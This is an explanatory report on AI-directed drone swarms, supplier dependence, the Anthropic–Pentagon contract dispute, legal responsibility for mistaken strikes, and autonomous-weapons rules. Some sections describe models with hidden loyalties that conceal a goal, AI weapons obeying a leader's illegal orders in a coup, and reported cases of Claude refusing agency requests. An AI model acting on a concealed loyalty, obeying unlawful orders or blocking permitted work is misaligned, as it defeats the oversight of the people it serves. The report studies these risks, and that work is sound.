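A commander who controls a swarm through limits set before launch depends on the model to obey them. The commander shares power over the swarm with the people who train the model and the company that supplies it. In a single-model design, each of them can affect every machine at once. If 60 rescue drones query one model on a supplier's computers, the supplier can ground the whole fleet by closing an account. If the drones carry copies of the model instead, the supplier cannot easily recall those copies, but a faulty replacement model would still reach all 60 drones.

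One person commands a swarm if every drone accepts that person's orders, even when each drone makes decisions with its own local controller and the swarm has no central computer.

### The argument about coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Until now, coups have needed people to carry them out, and soldiers can refuse. Autonomous weapons that replace soldiers and obey one leader would remove that check. Plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

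A badly designed chain of command is the most direct route to autonomous weapons carrying out an illegal order. A head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that the weapons obey orders from that office. If designers train the weapons to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, the weapons may obey the head of state even when the order is illegal.

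Forethought proposes that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to put small groups of weapons under different officers, so that a general can direct a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let a large group act as a unit but accept orders only after several people approve them. Larger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

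The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published it. It rests on invented scenarios and the history of coups, and does not quantify the risk. The hardest proposal to carry out is that autonomous weapons should refuse illegal orders even when a leader insists the orders are legal. Forethought acknowledges that the authorities may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and that the people who wrote the model's instructions would then have great influence over whose orders the weapons followed. It also warns that weapons trained to defer completely to a committee would let that committee stage a coup.

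### Hidden loyalties

Dividing command does not help if someone outside it secretly controls the weapons. A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else's interests. Forethought considers a senior executive at an AI developer the most likely source, though an official, an employee or a foreign state could also be responsible. The danger grows as AI systems take over building new models, because fewer people see how the models are trained. Models with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the next generation, long before any army tests a weapon.

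Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult at that time to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It expects both hiding and detection methods to improve, but doesn't claim to know which will be more effective. Detection requires access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its history. An army that receives only the finished model can test how it behaves, but may never recreate the situation in which it would act on a hidden loyalty.

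A hidden loyalty is a common-cause failure that somebody has planned. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers so that none can subvert enough weapons alone. But if the contractors all rely on one developer's AI to design or run their weapons, that developer could subvert all of them. The models must therefore come from several independent developers too. To check this, a buyer would have to ask each contractor which models run on the weapon and which helped write its software.

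Independence here means that models don't share a loyalty, whereas in the studies of shared errors it means that they don't make the same mistakes. Two very different models from one company could share a loyalty. Models from separate companies may still make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data.

Buying from several suppliers can make a hidden instruction less likely to reach a whole fleet but more likely to reach part of it. Suppose a rescue service divides its 60 drones equally among three suppliers, each with a 2% chance of delivering a model with a hidden instruction. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 60 drones are affected is eight in a million (0.02³), compared with 2% under one supplier. But the chance that at least 20 are affected rises from 2% to 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). If all three suppliers build on one developer's model and the 2% risk comes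 from that developer, the chance that all 60 are affected is 2% again.

For an army, the value of this trade depends on what a third of its weapons could do. If a coup needs only a few battalions, a third of the weapons might be enough to carry one out, unless the other two-thirds could stop it.

### What dividing control costs

Each extra supplier is another company that auditors must check and spies can attack. Forethought accepts that a single national AI project could better protect its models against theft and reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race. It still recommends avoiding such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

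Orders also take longer to arrive. If an order passes through three officers and each takes two minutes to read and forward it, the drones receive it six minutes late. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

Shared approval can be more dependable than relying on one officer, depending on how many must approve. Suppose each of three officers can be reached 95% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must approve an order, approval is possible only 86% of the time. If any two are enough, that rises to 99.3%, and still no officer can act alone. The two-officer rule occupies three people, though, and it fails if one broken network cuts them all off. It also suits changes of objective much better than defence against an incoming missile, which may leave no time for a second approval.

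These drawbacks make the safeguards easy to remove, especially in a crisis. Forethought therefore favours some safeguards that a government cannot remove alone, such as contracts that restrict how the government may use a model. In 2026 the US government and the AI developer Anthropic disputed contract terms of this kind.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed Claude was not yet reliable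 enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

The Pentagon held that a private company should not restrict the armed forces beyond what the law requires. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

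Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also objected that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

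Lin found little in the record to support these concerns. The "approval role" referred to a meeting at which, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that, but it would not have given the company a say in other decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation in question. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence about what each side could do with the model:

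| Stage | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains the model, which affects what it will refuse to do. | Can ask for changes. |
| Before use | Answers requests and feedback. | Tests each new model, as do cloud companies, and decides whether to approve it. |
| In use | Sets contract terms, but cannot see the prompts, enforce the terms technically, or alter or shut down the model. | Decides what to use the model for. |
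| Replacement | Can offer a newly trained model. | Decides whether to install it. |

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the first of the two laws. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier instead of buying Claude.

A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers interference by "any person" and, the appeals court held, requires no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department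 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that the model would not perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary, as Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

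The judges also read the evidence differently. According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem.

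The appeals court's concern applies to any model that an army does not train itself, because every developer influences what its model will refuse. Changing supplier changes which developer has that influence. Forethought wants models that can refuse unlawful orders, while the Pentagon fears that a refusal during an operation could get people killed. Both positions are reasonable, since a model that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake.

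People also disagree about who should set the limits. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a company may decline military business but should not keep a veto over lawful operations once it is embedded in military systems. Anthropic argued that it knew where Claude was likely to fail. Contract terms can prevent misuse of an unreliable model, but they also give an unelected company some say over how an army fights.

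### The move to several suppliers

By the time the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies in May, it had begun replacing Claude. A March memo required the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Replacing a supplier was therefore taking more than six months, even with an order from the president.

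Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model can change from month to month. He said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Having several suppliers protects against one company falling behind or withdrawing, but it protects a swarm against a shared flaw only if the swarm runs models from more than one supplier.

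Some contractual limits remained after the change of supplier. OpenAI said in its July 2026 principles that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first two restrictions resemble those that Anthropic refused to drop, but their practical effect depends on how each contract defines its terms and who interprets them.

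Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the second law, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

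On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. In the remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Those restrictions are broader than the two Anthropic kept in the negotiations Lin describes.

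Other countries face the same dependence on suppliers. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Palantir's Maven, an AI platform for analysing the battlefield and supporting command. Poland's defence minister said the country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this does not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to end the deal early. Holding the servers makes it harder for Palantir to cut off the system suddenly, but Poland may still need the company to improve or repair it.

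### What the AI companies offered the drone contest

The Pentagon's orchestrator contest raised the question of limits for each company that took part.

For two of the teams, OpenAI's model would only convert spoken commands. It would not plan or choose targets, but a mistranslated order could still misdirect every drone. OpenAI later banned directing autonomous weapons, but people could disagree about whether passing a spoken order to such a weapon counts as directing it.

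Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, citing records and people briefed on the matter.

**SpaceX** entered with xAI, which is now part of the same company. No public limit like OpenAI's is known for their entry.

Anthropic submitted a proposal to a drone swarm contest while it was still negotiating with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal did not necessarily contradict Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare, because an orchestrator can direct drones while a person selects every target. But the same software might later direct drones that select their own targets, and Anthropic could neither see nor technically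 prevent that change once it had delivered the model.

### Mission software that fits several aircraft

A military can reduce its dependence on one supplier by making the software easier to replace. The US Air Force is trying this with its uncrewed wingmen, aircraft designed to accompany crewed fighters. The wingmen have a common interface for mission software, which decides what an aircraft should do, so that different firms' programs can fly the same aircraft. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reports that one of the wingmen has already flown with crewed fighters, although its maker is still working towards a demonstration of real teamwork. (This aircraft is unrelated to Scout AI's orchestrator, also called Fury.)

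An interface of this kind sets the format of messages between two programs. A survey drone might report its position, speed and battery level in agreed units, and the mission software would send back the next location and height. If five companies' mission programs had to work with six types of drone, engineers might need 30 connections. With a common interface, they would need 11, one for each program and one for each type of drone.

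The Air Force can then change supplier without buying new aircraft, but the whole fleet may still run one model if every aircraft loads the most highly rated program. Forethought describes a similar scenario, in which an army can choose among several AI advisers but most of its personnel use the most capable one. A flaw in the interface could also affect every firm's software.

Each new combination of program and aircraft needs its own tests, because a program can send correctly formatted messages and still make poor decisions. Making programs easy to replace also gives more power to whoever approves new software, because a single update could change how the whole fleet behaves.

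### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

One US command may soon hold much of the power to choose and adapt this software. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to help the armed forces adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster. US military services normally buy equipment and train people, while separate commands direct operations. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command would combine procurement with operations and have "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander. It needs legislation from Congress, and the Pentagon aims to establish it on 1 October 2027.

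The plan would make improvements faster. If a unit found that its drones lost their way in smoke, the same organisation could pay for a fix, test it and send it out. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is to try out this way of working over the next year. Although the plan would centralise the institution, the team is also to move some decisions and money closer to frontline units.

Combining the two roles would let one organisation choose the models, approve changes to them and direct some of the machines that run them, although the announcement did not put every autonomous weapon under one commander's orders. A single command would have to seek variety in its models deliberately, whereas separate services might buy different ones simply because they choose separately. Vincent's report of the plan mentions neither a limit on how many machines one officer may command nor a minimum number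 of independent AI developers, the two safeguards that Forethought proposes. Congress could write both into the law required for the command.

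## Legal responsibility and the record of who decided what

When a swarm attacks the wrong people, the officer who launched it, the operator who approved a target, the official who cleared the latest update and the company that trained the model may all have contributed. A court has to look for a responsible person or state among them, because a model can't stand trial or pay compensation. The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed on draft text that places responsibility on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and rules out transferring it to machines.

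### Who answers for a mistake

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may owe compensation if they break the rules. Nobody has to show which officer or model was at fault. But the rules require attackers to do only what is feasible to check that a target is military, so a mistaken strike may be lawful if they did that. And victims can rarely sue a foreign state in their own courts.

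A commander commits a war crime by ordering an attack on civilians. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. The second rule fits autonomous weapons poorly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a model cannot commit one. A prosecutor would usually have to rely on the commander's own choices, such as launching a swarm over a crowded district after reports that its model confused ambulances with army vehicles.

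Whether an operator who approves a target is criminally responsible depends mainly on their state of mind. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, but an honest mistake is not enough. A country's own military law can also punish negligence, such as approving targets without looking at the pictures.

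Developers face the least legal risk. They could face criminal charges for knowingly helping someone commit a crime, but not for a faulty model alone. Suing them is also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects on three conditions: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. It is unclear how this applies to a trained model, since nobody can specify its behaviour precisely in advance. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September makes development teams fully accountable for code that AI helped them write, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This accountability is to the Pentagon and does not extend to people harmed by the software.

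### The responsibility gap

Even someone who can be held legally responsible may not deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker cannot foresee its later behaviour and its operator cannot correct it in time, so it would be unfair to blame either. Society must then give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

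Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly. The commander did not order the attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

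The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that an officer could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, so that someone would always be answerable. But criminal courts convict people for what they did and knew, so a volunteer might accept the blame without being guilty of a crime.

Another reply puts the fault in the decision to launch. A commander who could not predict the weapon's effects was reckless to use it, and one who could predict them is responsible in the ordinary way. The GGE on LAWS draft is consistent with this, since it prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Rare errors are harder to assign, because a commander may know that a model mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 without knowing which one. If that rate was low enough to justify the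 launch, a resulting death may be nobody's fault, as can happen with guided missiles and human pilots.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that and argue that it matters more whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states compensate victims of serious violations by autonomous weapons, even if no individual intended the violations. States would then have a reason to test more carefully, but there would still be no culprit of the kind Sparrow requires.

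Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. A model with fixed parameters can still surprise its users, but engineers can test the same model that soldiers will use. The GGE's draft would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention, including through learning during a mission.

### One mistaken strike, three causes

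Suppose a commander orders a small group of armed drones to destroy a particular army fuel lorry with a white stripe on its cab. The group has layered control and a human in the loop.

1. The planning model turns the order into a task for each drone but leaves out the stripe.
2. The perception model on one drone labels a dairy's milk tanker "military fuel lorry", with 91% confidence.
3. The operator's screen shows the label, a map and a small picture. The operator approves after six seconds, and the strike kills the tanker's driver.

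Getting any one of these steps right could have prevented the death, so causation alone doesn't identify who is responsible. Legal responsibility also depends on what each person knew and could have done. If the picture clearly showed a milk tanker, the operator may have been negligent. If it was too small to tell, or if 30 more requests were waiting, more of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen or set the pace. If the commander had read exercise reports that the planning model dropped details, the decision to launch is much harder to defend. If another 20 seconds with a larger picture would have revealed the mistake, the state may have failed to take a feasible precaution, whatever a court decides about the individuals.

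Using two models lets each developer blame the other. The company behind the planning model can argue that the perception model should have been able to tell a milk tanker from a fuel lorry without being told about the stripe. The company behind the perception model can reply that its model would have rejected the tanker if the task had mentioned the stripe. Both may be right. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If one model had done both jobs, one company would have had to explain both errors.

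Using more models can also produce more evidence. If a second perception model had correctly identified the milk tanker, and the operator had seen the disagreement and approved anyway, a prosecutor would have a much clearer case. If the models are all copies of one model, then once one copy has misclassified a tanker as a lorry, the commander has reason to expect the same error from every copy.

The responsibility gap that Matthias described can therefore arise with a single model if that model is unpredictable enough. Adding models mostly makes it harder to trace a fault and easier for each contributor to shift the blame, and good records can reduce both problems.

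### What investigators could establish

The place where decisions happen determines where the evidence is. The table applies each kind of control to the tanker strike.

| Control | What the records could establish | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One computer's log has the order, the plan, the drone's report and the approval in sequence. | The original picture, if the drone sent only a summary, and proof that the drone received each order. |
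| Layered | Comparing the planner's log with the drone's shows where the stripe disappeared. | The drone's log, if the strike destroyed the drone before it sent a copy. |
| Dispersed | Each drone's log has what it sensed, what its neighbours sent and what it did next. | The logs of lost drones, and any single moment at which the group decided. |

A dispersed group is the hardest to investigate. Suppose the decision to strike emerged from messages among five drones, and each drone's log has a 90% chance of surviving. If losses are independent, investigators would have all five logs only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Storing copies of each log on two other machines with the same chance of surviving would raise that to 99.5%. Sending the copies takes bandwidth and may be impossible when links are poor.

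Clocks on different drones also drift apart. If one runs three seconds slow, its log may show a message arriving before it was sent. Each drone can avoid this by keeping a counter. It adds one for every event, attaches the number to each message it sends, and raises its counter above the number on any message it receives. A cause then always has a lower number than its effect, even if the clocks disagree.

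Under any kind of control, the logs need enough detail to reconstruct the decision:

| What to record | What it could settle about the tanker |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and written instructions | Whether the drone was running the version that the army approved |
| Inputs | Whether the planner received the detail about the stripe, and what the camera could see |
| Outputs, including confidence and rejected answers | Whether "milk tanker" was a close second |
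| Messages sent and received | Whether another drone had reported a dairy nearby |
| Approvals | Who approved, which version of the plan, and what was on the screen |
| Times | Whether the operator had six seconds or sixty to decide |

The log should include the model's digital fingerprint as well as its version name, because somebody may change a model without renaming it. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and it would almost certainly differ if anyone had altered them. Investigators can then feed the stored picture to an identical copy and see whether it makes the same mistake, even if the strike destroyed the original. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the log must also contain the answer the model actually gave. The model's own explanation is just another output and may not describe what produced the decision.

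If 20 drones each save a two-megabyte picture every second for two hours, keeping every picture would take 288 gigabytes. To reduce storage, the system could keep only the pictures that led to a label, an approval or a change of plan, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a model that fails to detect a person produces no label to trigger the recording.

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but its policy section does not specify what a log must contain. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's new software guidance requires teams to list the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. That list could reveal a shared origin, for example if two contractors' programs both came from the same coding model, but it would not record what a weapon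 did on a mission.

### Approving the parts and approving the group

Before an army uses a new weapon, its lawyers check whether the law of war would forbid it in some or all circumstances, and engineers test whether it works as intended. These reviews usually cover a particular system for a particular use. Two models can each pass separately but fail when used together, because each one's outputs become the other's inputs.

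Suppose a planning model tells flood-survey drones which bridge to photograph, and a perception model on each drone finds it. Testers give the perception model complete descriptions, and it picks the wrong bridge 1% of the time, which meets the limit. When a description lacks an important detail, it picks the wrong one 12% of the time. The planning model leaves out such a detail in 5% of its instructions, which its own testers consider acceptable. Together the two choose the wrong bridge

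0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%

of the time, so the combination exceeds the limit although both models passed their own tests.

Now suppose the supplier updates the planning model to write shorter instructions, and the updated model leaves out a detail 20% of the time. The error rate rises to 3.2%. The perception model has not changed and its old test result is still correct, but that result no longer predicts how the group will perform.

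Testing every combination of model versions takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If a group uses three models, and each may be running its current or previous version, there are eight combinations, which require about 24,000 trials in total. Mixed versions are likely in a dispersed swarm, where some drones may be out of contact when an update arrives. Refusing to launch until every drone reports the same approved set of versions would avoid most of these mixtures. A single-model design has fewer combinations, but one update may change both planning and perception on every robot at once.

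Under the Department of Defense directive, testers must examine any change made after a weapon's first operational tests. Senior officials must approve the weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The GGE's draft would also require a review of changes with a "significant" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, asked governments to delete that word because it could exempt too many changes from review.

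With a threshold of this kind, reviewers may not know whether an update has a significant effect until they have tested the whole group, as the bridge example shows. Small changes can also add up. If reviewers act only when the error rate rises by more than 0.5 percentage points, ten updates that each raise it by 0.3 points will not trigger a review if reviewers compare each one with the previous version. Comparing each update with the last approved version would trigger a review at the second update.

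Pressure to approve weapons faster makes these definitions more important. A Pentagon memo on defences against drones, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally limits legal reviews to ten days once lawyers have the information they need. It also forbids repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. With learned software, someone must still decide whether a new model version counts as the same configuration.

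Monitoring after delivery can catch problems that testing missed, but it is not guaranteed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

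### Should the software count as the weapon?

In July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed reviewing the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. Their paper, *Defining Autonomy*, argues that officials look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the software that commands it increasingly chooses the target. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs on a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere.

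The problem they describe can arise under the current directive. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so a reviewer might leave out a planning computer at the base and an unarmed scout drone, even if the two together choose what an armed drone strikes. Another reviewer could include both, because the definition depends on what a system does. The CSIS wording would settle whether to include the planning computer.

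The proposal's scope is less clear. Under the definition, the group that struck the milk tanker would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person approved the target. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the planning and perception models from the tanker example, and perhaps route planners and translation software too. Reviewing all of these separately would take a lot of work and could still miss errors that appear only when they run together.

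Tan, writing for the legal site Just Security the same month, wanted a narrower update that keeps the Pentagon's existing categories. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of each target. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may search for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original group is responsible if the swarm then breaks the law of war.

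Tan's clarification would help establish what the commander authorised, and the CSIS definition would help establish which software needs review. The two proposals are compatible. Tan also expects autonomy to move from single weapons to networks of connected machines. Neither proposal sets a test for a combination of models.

### The rules as they stand

The Pentagon's directive dates from 2012, and the current public version from January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals, so the group in the tanker example would be too. Some defensive weapons are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, such as those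 protecting a base from incoming missiles. Every weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to revise the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could put US and allied forces at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it cut testing or human judgement. The Pentagon had not released a revision by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and none appears to have become public by 5 December.

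The memorandum does not settle who is responsible for a mistaken strike. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it makes commanders at every level personally accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. The Pentagon has also revised its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished text from April in which the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

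Congress may write more detailed rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would turn the directive's review process into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would give investigators much of what they need in the tanker case. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help commanders learn of a flaw in a shared model before it causes failures in their own copies. But the office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

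The Senate draft was not yet law in June, and Liang called its passage uncertain. Its plan for a robotics command is also in doubt. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the defence bill for the Autonomous Warfare Command looked weak.

Governments have made slower progress in Geneva, where they discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group's final report, adopted in September, keeps a description of autonomous weapons and affirms the need for human judgement and control, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version drops references to predictability, explainability and traceability, which lets investigators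 follow a decision back to its source. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that the remaining references to human control create no new legal standard.

A News reports that on 21 November the convention's members gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block a treaty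 in 2028 as well.

None of these rules is known to set requirements specifically for swarms or for the number of models that control a weapon:

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Swarms | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | In force since 2023, revision overdue | Its policy and approval rules cover them only as weapon systems | Not mentioned in those rules |
| Senate draft | Committee text from June | No specific rule reported | No specific rule reported |
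| Geneva talks | Two-year mandate to develop an instrument | The December 2025 draft could cover them but does not name them | Not mentioned in that draft |

The Geneva draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. Under that description, a swarm and all its models could count as one system, or each drone could count as its own. The draft also calls for limits on the number of attacks a system can make autonomously. If the limit is two, a swarm of 20 drones may make two attacks if the swarm is one system, or 40 if each drone is.
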